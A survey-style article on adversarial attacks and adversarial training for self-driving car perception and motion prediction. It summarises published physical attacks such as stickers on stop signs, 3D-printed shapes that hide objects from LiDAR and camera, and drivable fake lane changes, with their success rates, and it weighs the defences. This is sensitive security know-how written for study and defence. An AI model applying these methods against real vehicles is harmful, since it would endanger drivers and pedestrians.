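# Adversarial training for self-driving cars: perception, prediction, planning and the limits of test specifications

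## Self-driving systems, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a machine-learning method that exposes a model during training to inputs or situations chosen to make it fail. It grew out of work on image recognition in the early 2010s, when researchers found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make a network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. In self-driving cars, the term has a broader meaning. It can mean training a camera system on altered images, or training the software that picks the car's path against simulated drivers that an algorithm steers towards a crash.

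How adversarial training can help a self-driving car depends on which part of the system it is applied to and how the other parts use that part's output.

### From sensors to steering

The classical self-driving car runs a chain of separate programs, each passing its results to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the chain as starting with the sensors. Cameras record colour and texture. LiDAR measures distance by timing pulses of laser light, and radar does something similar with radio waves. A localisation program combines these readings with satellite positioning, and often with a detailed stored map, to work out where the car is.

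Next, perception detects and classifies what is around the car. Its output is typically a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian", a position and a velocity. Prediction forecasts where each listed object will move over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car itself, which researchers call the ego vehicle, and control turns the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

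If perception misses a pedestrian, the prediction stage can't forecast that person's movements and the planning stage can't plan to avoid them. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, warn that perception faults usually spread, because the later stages act on perception's output with little or no human oversight. But an error may also be corrected before it affects the driving, as when a detector misses someone in one video frame and finds them in the next, well before the car has to brake. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, apply this point to the whole literature on attacks, noting that a mistake in one component need not affect the system. How often it does is a contested empirical question.

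Companies also use different sensors for perception. Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras, LiDAR and radar, while Tesla's rely on cameras alone. If an altered image fools the camera network, Waymo's other sensors may still correct the error, but Tesla's cars have no other type of sensor to check against. However, Li and colleagues cite work in which attackers fooled all the sensors at once.

The chain can fail even without an attacker, because engineers tune each program to its own score, and a perception program with an excellent detection score may still leave out what the planner needs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes end-to-end driving as a response to these brittle interfaces. An end-to-end driving network is one trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or a control command. Because engineers train all of it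 together, a bad path at the output leads to corrections in every layer, including those that read the raw pixels. Tesla switched to this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network.

The label "end-to-end" is a little misleading because, as Guan and colleagues stress, many current end-to-end networks still contain recognisable stages for detection, mapping and prediction. They are end-to-end because those stages are trained to serve the final plan. For adversarial training, the practical difference is that researchers can attack and harden a modular car's detector on its own, whereas in an end-to-end network they can compute how each pixel affects the path the car will take. An attacker with a copy of the network can do the same.

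### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds in its guide to attacks on machine learning that a person would still recognise what an altered picture shows. Researchers described adversarial examples for spam filters in 2004, before modern neural networks. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists attacks on traffic-sign recognition, vehicle detection, LiDAR perception, lane detection, trajectory prediction and the software that locates the car on its map.

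A claim that a model "resists attack" is meaningless without a threat model, a description of what an attacker knows and can change.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its internal weights. Few real attackers would know this much, but NIST says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge. They may be able to submit inputs and watch the outputs, and NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Or they may train a substitute model and attack that, hoping the same attack will work on the original, which it often does.

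Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. A digital attack changes the pixel values that enter the network, which assumes access to the data inside the car. A physical attack changes something the camera records, for example by putting stickers on a road sign or a pattern on the back of a vehicle. Physical attacks are harder because the pattern has to work despite the camera's limits and keep working as distance, viewing angle and light change while the car approaches.

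### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple arithmetic explanation of why a change that nobody can see can affect a network.

A toy pedestrian detector reads the brightness of 100 pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies every reading by a weight of 0.05, and adds up the products. If the total reaches 2.5, it reports a pedestrian. Suppose a real pedestrian produces a total of 2.56.

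Now darken every pixel by 0.02, which is about five steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. Each pixel takes 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 off the total. That is nothing. But there are 100 pixels and they all push the same way, so the total falls by 0.1, from 2.56 to 2.46, and the detector no longer reports anyone. (In a more realistic detector some weights are negative. The attacker then brightens those pixels and darkens the others, and the result looks like faint noise instead of a dimmer picture.)

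Random noise of the same strength has a much smaller effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.001 × √100 = 0.01. The pedestrian's margin of 0.06 is six times that, so random noise would almost never hide the pedestrian. The gap widens as the number of pixels grows. With 10,000 pixels and weights of the same size, the worst-case shift grows a hundredfold, to 10, while the typical random shift grows only tenfold, to 0.1.

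Training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested both on a network that reads handwritten digits. Without any special training, the network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. Two versions trained on random noise did about as badly, getting 86.2% and 90.4% wrong. The version trained on attacks got only 17.9% wrong, though it was still highly confident in its mistakes.

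The arithmetic is only a rough guide for deep networks. It assumes that a network behaves like the toy detector near any one image, so that effects simply add. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found it false. The network's response is less linear along the direction of an attack than along a random direction. The attacks still work, but exactly why they work in deep networks is less settled than the toy example suggests.

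### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the model that makes the smallest error on average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as a contest between a trainer and an attacker:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The input, such as a camera image, is x, and its correct label is y. θ (theta) is the full set of the model's adjustable weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ (delta) to the image, and Δ (capital delta) is the set of changes the threat model allows, such as every change that moves no pixel by more than some limit ε (epsilon). "Max" means that the attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss the most. E is the average over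 images and labels drawn from the data, and "min" means that the trainer picks the weights that keep this average worst-case loss as low as possible. The order of "min" and "max" matters because the attacker chooses δ after the trainer has set the weights, and knows what they are.

In the toy detector, the inner problem can be solved by hand, and the solution is to darken everything by 0.02. This lowers the pedestrian's total to 2.46. The trainer can respond either by raising the total that real pedestrians produce or by shrinking the weights, since the damage always equals 0.02 times the sum of the weights' sizes.

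A deep network permits no such shortcut, so Mądry and colleagues search for the worst change with a procedure called projected gradient descent. One round of training with it goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Give each image a random starting change from within the allowed set.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would make the model's answer worse.
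4. Move every pixel a small fixed step in the harmful direction.
5. Pull any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times.
7. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust the weights θ so that the loss on them falls, still using the original, correct labels.
8. Move on to the next batch and build its attacks against the updated model.

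Step 7 ignores the fact that changing the model can change the worst attack against it. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues used the method.

They tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. For each training image, they ran seven rounds of search for an attack that changed each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. The resulting network had a clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered inputs, of 87.3%, about eight points below the 95.2% that the same design reached with ordinary training. Under a stronger, 20-round attack, its accuracy fell to 45.8%. Seven rounds of search plus one weight update also require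 roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. These results are from 2017, but NIST still lists lower clean accuracy and heavy computation as drawbacks of adversarial training, which it counts among only three families of defence that have held up.

Adversarial training can fail when the search for adversarial examples is too crude. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on examples found with a single large step instead of many small ones, the networks learned to resist single-step attacks but had no resistance to multi-step ones. Small networks did even worse, and some assigned every picture to the same class.

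If the loss were low for every δ in Δ, no permitted attack could succeed. That guarantee would not cover changes outside Δ, and failing to find a damaging change does not prove that none exists. Choosing Δ is difficult for a car because glare, rain and a sticker on a sign all change some pixels greatly, and a limit of 8 steps out of 255 does not describe any of them.

### Changing what the car senses, changing what others do

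All the examples so far change how the car sees a scene without changing what is in it, so the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". Li and colleagues classify these cases as static scenarios, along with fog, motion blur and badly exposed images, which can cause perception errors without any attacker.

Dynamic scenarios change the traffic and therefore the right driving decision. For example, a neighbouring car may cut in sharply, even though the sensors may report this perfectly. In an adversarial scenario, an algorithm chooses the other road users' behaviour to make the driving system fail. The min-max idea also applies to planners, but the attacker now picks manoeuvres, within limits set by physics and plausible human behaviour, and the test is whether the cars collided rather than whether the output matches a correct label.

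Explaining this kind of training requires some terms from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. A driving policy is the learned rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. A reward is a number that scores the outcome, higher for progress along the route and lower for a collision. Training adjusts the policy towards actions that earn more reward. Because a half-trained policy could crash a real car, the trials take place in a simulator, a program that computes how the road, the car and the surrounding traffic respond. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-phase method in which the network first learns to copy human drivers and is then trained by reinforcement learning on the rare and dangerous situations that recordings of human driving hardly contain.

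### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

There are two ways to find out whether any of this has helped, and they can disagree badly.

Open-loop testing runs the network on a recorded drive and scores its output against what the human driver did. It is easy to run and repeat, but the network's decisions don't change the recording. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the test therefore cannot show whether errors accumulate or whether the car could recover from one. In closed-loop testing, the car's actions change what happens next. If it drifts towards the kerb, the kerb is closer in the next image. This matters most for networks trained to copy human drivers because, according to *LaWanle* (2026), their errors compound once the car leaves the situations the human drivers were in.

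Open-loop scores can also penalize good driving. If the human driver passed a parked van on the left and the network would have waited behind it, the difference counts as error, even though waiting would have been safe.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop scores. For seven driving methods, it compared the distance between the planned and recorded paths with the closed-loop score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes that *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller error perfectly predicted a better score. With only seven methods, that is too weak to distinguish from chance. A newer open-loop score, which checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress,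 had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight methods, where 1 would be perfect. Eight is still a small sample, and the two rankings did not fully agree. The method with the best open-loop collision record came fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to driving so cautious that it incurred penalties for slowness.

Closed-loop results also have a weakness, since they are only as reliable as the simulator. *LaWanle* excluded benchmarks built on CARLA, the simulator behind Bench2Drive, on the grounds that its game-engine images and small number of scripted scenes let a policy learn the simulator's peculiarities instead of how to drive on real roads.

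People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some would harden the networks themselves against worst-case inputs, so that no small change to an image or a forecast can mislead the car. Others would train the planner against an opponent that searches for ways to make it crash. This worries researchers who want the danger in training to be realistic and avoidable, because a planner learns little from a crash that no driver could have prevented. Another group relies on very varied training data and overlapping sensors, and thinks the effort of targeted hardening is better spent elsewhere. Some critics object to letting whoever writes the test specification, meaning the scenarios, measures and pass marks by which developers train and judge a system, define safety for everyone else on the road.

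## The case for training perception against worst-case inputs

Security researchers argue for hardening perception against worst-case inputs because attackers don't pick inputs at random. Suppose a network that reads road signs fails on one particular pattern of marks, which appears by accident on one sign in ten million. The failure would hardly matter if it only happened by chance, but someone who works out the pattern can stick it on a sign deliberately. Average accuracy on ordinary test data won't reveal the flaw, because that data contains almost no inputs of this kind.

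Better detectors can still be vulnerable to attack. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared older and newer LiDAR detectors on several standard datasets. The newer ones did much better on clean data but were still fragile when an attacker shifted the laser points in a coordinated way, even for objects close to the car.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, assume a white-box attacker. They consider this plausible because an attacker can buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its software, as researchers have done with Tesla's Autopilot, and because some driving software is open source.

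### Signs, rooftops and traffic cones

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied the argument to real road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted a classifier to read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Because the camera would be moving, they searched for the pattern that worked best on average over many views. They confined the pattern to the surface of the sign and made it resemble graffiti.

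Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the classifier label it a speed-limit sign in all the laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car driving towards it at up to 20 mph. Without the stickers, the classifier read the sign correctly in every frame, and it was right on 91% of its test set. Another pattern, which looked like scrawled words, fooled the classifier in only two thirds of the laboratory photographs.

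This attack targeted a classifier, which only has to name the sign in a picture it is given. Eykholt and colleagues cropped the signs out of the frames by hand. When they cropped more loosely, the rate of speed-limit readings fell to 70%, though 90% of the classifier's labels were still wrong. A real car first has to find the sign, using a detector, and other researchers had reported that detectors at the time withstood such physical attacks. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to a detector.

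Stickers change an object's colour but not its shape, so LiDAR barely detects them, and attacks on LiDAR change the shape instead. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) tested the LiDAR software of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The software missed a 3D-printed adversarial object in all 36 frames recorded from a passing car, but detected an ordinary box in 12 of 18 frames.

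Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, hid cars from LiDAR detectors by simulating an object on each car's roof. They computed the reflections the object would produce and added them to recordings from KITTI, a public collection of driving data. The object hid 77.3% of the cars that a detector called PIXOR had found without it, compared with 57.5% for PointPillar and 32.3% for PointRCNN. A car counted as hidden if no reported box overlapped its true outline by more than 70%, so the detectors may have misplaced the boxes for some of these cars rather than missed them entirely.

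They also tested objects that people carry on their car roofs. An ordinary canoe hid the car from PIXOR in 26.9% of cases and an ordinary couch in 23.3%. Reshaping the couch by at most 3 cm raised the couch's rate to 68.6%. This supports the security researchers' side, because it shows that a search for worst cases can turn up faults that matter even if nobody ever attacks a car.

All these attacks fool a single sensor, so data from another sensor may still correct the error. Cao and colleagues attacked the camera and LiDAR together by changing an object's shape, which alters both the camera's pixels and the laser's reflections. They searched for shapes that would hide a traffic cone, a bench or a toy car, and tested them on four pairings of camera and LiDAR networks from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source system, with 100 recorded scenes for each object. Both networks missed the object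 in at least 91% of scenes, although its surface had moved by only about 3.4 cm on average.

Random dents of about the same size hid the cone from the system in only 8% of scenes, so a developer who tested it on randomly dented cones would have found few failures.

The physical evidence is more limited. A LiDAR on a real car missed a 3D-printed adversarial cube in 107 of 108 frames but detected a normal cube in 84 of 99. Cao and colleagues tested camera and LiDAR together on a scale model of a road, where both networks missed a printed adversarial cone at 18 of 20 positions. In a simulator, Apollo drove into the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and stopped in all 100 runs with an ordinary cone. The researchers did not test the whole attack on a real car because of cost and safety.

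Later research has left much of this gap open. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving perception published between 2019 and 2025. Most of the studies examine attacks on a single sensor, and real-world testing is still limited. Khan and colleagues regard the software that combines sensor data as a target in its own right, because an attacker can exploit the rules it uses to resolve disagreements between sensors.

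### From one label to many boxes

Mądry and colleagues designed their min-max training for networks that give a whole picture one label. A detector reports many objects, each with a label and a box, so its loss has two parts:

L = L_class + L_position

An object detector's classification loss grows when the labels are wrong, and its localization loss grows when the boxes are in the wrong place. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that an attack on either loss damages both tasks, because they rely on the same early layers. However, the gradients of the two losses often call for different changes to a given pixel.

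For example, suppose that brightening one pixel raises the classification loss by 3 and lowers the position loss by 2, while brightening a second pixel lowers the classification loss by 2 and raises the position loss by 3. An attack on the total loss brightens both pixels, which raises each loss by only 1. An attack on classification alone brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which raises the classification loss by 5 but improves the position estimate. Training on the combined attack therefore exposes the network to only a weak attack on each task.

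Zhang and Wang therefore build two altered copies of each training image, one that attacks the labels and one that attacks the positions. They compute the total loss on each and train on the copy with the higher loss. To save computing time, they run each attack for a single step from a random starting point. Training on single-step attacks had failed badly in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, but these detectors held up fairly steadily as the test attacks took more steps.

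The table gives their results on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Training | Clean images | Attack on labels | Attack on positions |
|---|---|---|---|
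| Ordinary | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Attacks on the total loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Attacks on labels only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Attacks on positions only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| The worse of the two attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

The hardened detector is still of some use under attack, unlike the ordinary one, but it scores a third lower on clean images, a loss that a carmaker is very unlikely to accept. On COCO, a harder dataset with 80 kinds of object, hardening lowered the clean score from 39.8 to 27.8 and raised the score under a published attack from 2.8 to 16.5.

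Later work has tried to make detectors more robust with fewer drawbacks. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) caps each part of the loss so that neither dominates. RobustDet, the detector in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), classifies each image as clean or altered and uses different weights for each kind. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), RobustDet outperforms Zhang and Wang's method on both kinds of image, but its scores on the two still differ by at least 20 points.

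Results on a related task are more encouraging. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) presents a modified form of adversarial training for networks that identify where a street photograph was taken. With this method, one network correctly located 47.3% of attacked photographs and lost 4.6 points of accuracy on clean ones. Plain adversarial training reached only 21.7% on attacked photographs, even when allowed to lose 10 points on clean ones.

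### Patches and point clouds

Faint noise over a whole image is also the wrong threat model for a road, where an attacker can change only a small area, but as much as paint allows. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, adapt the training objective with a mask:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + M·δ, y) ]

M is a grid with ones where the patch sits and zeros everywhere else, so the change δ affects only the patch. The pixels inside the patch can take almost any value.

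Li, Zhu and colleagues place the patch at random within the object's box, because if it always sat in the same spot relative to the object, the network could learn to find the object by looking for the patch. They then divide the patch into smaller squares and keep the half with the largest gradients, where a change does the most harm. Earlier methods found good positions by trying them one after another, which takes a lot of computation when a street scene contains dozens of objects.

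Li, Zhu and colleagues also bring the computation needed for adversarial training close to that of ordinary training. They compute the gradients for the pixels and the weights in the same backward pass, and carry each perturbation over to the next step.

LiDAR data needs a different kind of change because a point cloud is a list of positions in space, not a grid of pixels. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes attacks that shift, remove or add points. Shifting works like projected gradient descent on images, but it changes the points' positions instead of pixel values. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, consider point clouds harder to attack than images, but the damage can still be severe. In *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), shifts of up to 10 cm left a PointPillars detector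 with 10.6% of its clean score on KITTI.

Tu and colleagues point out that a real LiDAR could not record many of these altered clouds, because its lasers fire at fixed angles. They trained PIXOR against simulated rooftop objects instead. Finding the worst object from scratch for each update would have taken far too long, so they changed the object by one step per detector update and started with a new random object every 30 steps.

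Afterwards they searched for a new object to beat the hardened detector. Its success rate was 10.8%, down from 77.3%, while average precision on ordinary KITTI data fell only from 74.37 to 73.97. This is a much better trade-off than Zhang and Wang's, perhaps because a strange object on a roof doesn't change the rest of the scene.

However, Tu and colleagues also trained a detector on random rooftop shapes, without any attacker. The attack's success rate fell to 14.4%, nearly as far as with adversarial training, and the clean score rose slightly to 74.92. Random noise had been almost useless for training on handwritten digits, but here the random examples were of the right kind, unfamiliar objects on car roofs. That seems to explain most of the improvement, rather than the worst-case search.

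### Four defences on OpenPilot and YOLO

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares adversarial training with three other defenses on two networks. One comes from OpenPilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance system, and estimates the distance to the car ahead. The other is YOLOv8, a widely used detector, which the researchers set to detect only stop signs.

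The simplest defence was image processing, such as blurring or randomly resizing each frame before it reaches the network. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar internal descriptions for two altered versions of the same picture and different descriptions for different pictures. The diffusion defence uses an image-generating model to redraw each frame without the perturbation. For adversarial training, Chen and colleagues retrained the networks on images altered by either one attack or a mixture of four.

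The strongest attack on the distance estimates was Auto-PGD, a multi-step attack that adjusts its own step size. When the car ahead was within 20 metres, it made the network overestimate the distance by 34.45 metres on average, so a car 15 metres away would seem about 50 metres away. In the table below, negative errors mean the network placed the car too close. Auto-PGD did little to the stop-sign detector, so the last column shows the detector's mAP under a single-step attack instead. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

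| Defence | Distance error, car within 20 m | Distance error, car at 60–80 m | Stop-sign score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | 72.7 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | 85.5 |
| Random resizing and noise | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | 75.6 |
| Contrastive learning | not tested | not tested | 75.7–79.7 |
| Mixed adversarial training | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | 88.6 |
| Diffusion | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 97.8 |

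Diffusion scores best in two of the three columns, but it takes one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres. Adversarial training adds no running time after training, and Chen and colleagues regard it as a straightforward and effective choice.

Chen and colleagues also report that, on images with plain random noise, the network with mixed adversarial training underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres away by an average of 43.04 metres. They explain this as a trade-off of training that favours nearby cars. That doesn't fit their other figures very well, since the same network was off by less than 1.5 metres at that range under each of the other three attacks. Whatever the cause, a car that brakes because its network underestimates the distance to traffic by 40 metres is a hazard to whoever is behind it.

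The comparison probably also overstates the benefit of adversarial training, because Chen and colleagues made the attacked images in advance and did not attack the retrained networks afresh. On these images, training on random noise alone did surprisingly well, cutting the 34.45-metre error to 7.43 metres. Goodfellow and colleagues' results suggest that it would do much worse against an attacker who responded to the new network. The comparison also omits the adversarially trained networks' scores on clean images, so it is impossible to tell how much accuracy they lost on ordinary roads.

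### Attacks that the training left out

Critics of adversarial training object that it protects mainly against the attacks used in training. It can also make a detector more vulnerable to other attacks. Chen and colleagues trained one stop-sign detector on images made with Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method, then tested it with the single-step attack. It scored 40.8, while the detector with no defence scored 72.7.

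Recent work on bird's-eye-view networks, which merge the pictures from several cameras into a map of the scene from above, also supports adversarial training. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), a camouflage pattern on vehicles cut the detection score of one such network, BEVFormer-base, from 0.618 to 0.191. Further training on 500 camouflaged examples brought the score back to 0.615. The score of a second network, CVT, fell from 0.609 to 0.307 and recovered to 0.567.

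This appears to solve the problem almost completely, but the training examples came from the same attack that the network then faced. *SABER* (2025) tested a similar network, BEVDet, against a different attack after replacing a tenth of its training data with images altered by projected gradient descent. The network's scores still dropped substantially when an adversarial 3D object was placed in the scene, even though the object was designed to fool the original network and had not been adapted to the defence.

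*LipSSD* (2026) offers a plausible reason. Adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one attack goal, one limit on the size of the change to the input and one loss function, and a network can learn to resist only attacks that fit that combination.

Defenders of the method answer, first, that defences should face harder tests. Yan and Yin describe an adaptive attack as one in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it. Tu and colleagues ran such a test by making a new rooftop object to fool their hardened detector, so their 10.8% deserves more trust than a score on stored images. Adaptive attacks are also a problem for rival defences. Cao and colleagues found that smoothing the sensor data cut the success of their cone attack from 100% to 66%, but they note that attackers already know how to bypass such filters.

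The second answer is to train on a wider threat model. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that training on patches alone gave poor protection against adversarial clothing, whose patterns cover most of a person's body. Larger patches gave even less protection, possibly because they hid so much of the object that the network had little left to learn from. The team therefore combined small, strong patches with faint noise over the whole image. The resulting detector reached an average precision of 60.2% and 56.4% against two kinds of adversarial clothing not used in training, even though the attacks were adaptive. The first figure is about 30 points higher than that of the best earlier defence. Zhang and Wang's detectors also gained some protection against new attacks. Their scores rose from 0.3 to 28.5 and from 6.6 to 44.9 against two published attacks not used in training.

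So the objection holds for narrow training but is too strong as a claim about adversarial training in general. Protection can extend to attacks that resemble those in the training mixture, and researchers can widen the mixture. However, they cannot be sure that it covers new attacks, and certified defences, which would give a mathematical guarantee, are still at an early stage for detectors.

Widening the mixture also takes a lot of computation when the attacks are physical. Cao and colleagues tried adversarial training on the camera network against their camera-and-LiDAR attack, using a bench as the object. Each step of the search required rendering the object for both sensors and attacking two networks together, which limited them to two steps per example. After 900 passes through the training data, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. Adding ready-made adversarial examples to the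 training data instead lowered the success rate to 69%. They suspect that two steps were too few to find attacks worth training on. It remains unclear how much a full search would help and whether it would be computationally feasible.

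## The case for hardening motion prediction and end-to-end driving networks

An attacker may be able to fool the prediction stage just by driving near a self-driving car, whereas fooling a detector requires making something and putting it where the sensors will record it. A predictor forecasts a vehicle's path from its positions over the past few seconds, so anyone driving nearby supplies part of the predictor's input. The forecast can therefore be wrong even if the cameras and LiDAR have measured every position correctly.

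Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a fake lane change. A car drives alongside the self-driving car and stays in its own lane, but strays from its normal path by up to half a metre. On the normal path, the forecast had an average sideways error of 0.18 metres. On the altered path, it put the car an average of 1.27 metres too far to the left, as if it were about to cut in. Under the planning rules of Baidu's Apollo, the self-driving car would then brake at 12 m/s², which is harder than its software allows in normal driving, and the vehicle behind might hit it. The researchers also reproduced the attack on Apollo in a simulator.

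Vehicles on the altered paths tend to speed up and slow down a lot, as a small fraction of ordinary drivers do. The search for these paths therefore also finds faults that matter even without an attacker, as with the rooftop objects.

### Attacks that a car can drive

The attack starts from a recorded path and looks for the small changes that spoil the forecast most:

max over δ of (1/T) Σ ‖p_t(x + δ) − y_t‖

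Here x is the recorded history of the attacker's car and δ is the set of shifts to its past positions. The predictor's forecast for future step t is p_t, the car's true position at that step is y_t, and T is the number of future steps. The attacker maximises the average distance between the forecast and true positions, which is also the standard score for predictors.

For a fake lane change to the left, Zhang, Hu and colleagues count only the leftward part of the error, (p_t − y_t) · r, where r is the unit vector pointing left. If the forecast is 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres too far left at three successive steps, the attack's score is the average, 1.0 metre.

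Without limits, the strongest attack would be unrealistic, such as a car that jumps ten metres sideways between two frames. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore let each position move by at most 1 metre, because a car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 1 metre to spare on each side. Speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes must also stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset. If a path breaks a limit, the program shrinks all the shifts together until the path is within the limits.

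Across three predictors and three datasets, these attacks raised the average error by 167%, and 62.2% of them pushed the forecast off by more than half a lane. Yan and Yin criticize much of the research on prediction for assuming white-box attackers, although most driving systems are black boxes to outsiders. This assumption may matter less for motion prediction than for images. On the one dataset where Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared both kinds of attacker, those who could only query the predictor did about as well as those with full access, since a short path contains few numbers to search over.

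Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) object in *AdvDO* that these limits allow paths no car could drive. The nuScenes dataset they use records positions only twice a second, and accelerations calculated from such sparse points can exceed 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. The earlier attack also did not limit curvature (how tightly a path bends), so its paths could turn more sharply than a car's steering allows.

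AdvDO searches over the driver's controls instead of the car's positions. It first fills in the gaps between the recorded points with a smooth, drivable path. It then changes the acceleration a and the curvature κ (kappa) at each moment, and computes the path with a "bicycle model", which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one back wheel:

new speed = v + a·Δt
new heading = θ + v·κ·Δt

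In each short time step Δt, the car moves a distance v·Δt along its heading. On a curve with a 20-metre radius, the curvature κ is 1/20, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second turns by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, each second. Every step is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a slight change in steering would alter the forecast. The search favours paths that increase forecast error and penalises those that come close to other cars, stray more than about a metre from the original path or exceed the vehicle's physical limits.

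Cao, Xiao and colleagues then gave the older attack realistic limits, including one on curvature, and it almost stopped working. The older attack raised the average error of a predictor called AgentFormer only from 1.83 to 1.88 metres, whereas AdvDO raised it to 3.39 metres under similar physical limits. So the weakness is real, but the older method was bad at finding drivable paths that exploit it, perhaps because it shrinks the whole attack whenever one part breaks a limit.

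AdvDO reports that altered paths raise a predictor's error by more than 50% on ordinary measures and more than 37% on planning-aware ones, compared with unaltered paths. The planning-aware measures give more weight to forecasts that would change the self-driving car's plan, so a bad forecast for a car two streets away hardly counts.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues also connected the attacked predictor to two simple planners and ran 150 scenes. When the car followed one six-second plan without updating it, one planner crashed in 26 scenes and the other in 10. When it replanned every half second, crashes fell to 12 and 7. Frequent replanning evidently corrects some bad forecasts before they cause a crash, though the other cars in these tests replayed their recorded paths and could not swerve or brake to avoid a collision.

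### Training the predictor

Zhang, Hu and colleagues decided against adversarial training because it is resource-intensive and, in their view, protects poorly against attacks with goals other than those used in training. They tried two less demanding defences: adding random but physically plausible shifts to the training paths, and smoothing out the jerky changes of speed that their attacks produced. Compared with undefended predictors, the two defences together reduced error under attack by 28% according to the paper's introduction, or 26% according to its results section. Error on normal paths rose by 11%.

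Adversarial training by Cao, Xiao and colleagues cut AgentFormer's error under AdvDO's attack from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, removing a little over half of the error the attack had added. But on unaltered paths, the share of forecasts that ran off the road rose from 4.7% to 8.1%. When they trained on the older attack's less realistic paths instead, that share reached 10.2% and the protection was weaker.

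*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines why standard adversarial training works poorly for predictors. Many predictors produce several possible futures by drawing random numbers, which makes the gradient that guides the attack noisy. The paper's method, RobustTraj, replaces the random draw with its most likely value when searching for an attack.

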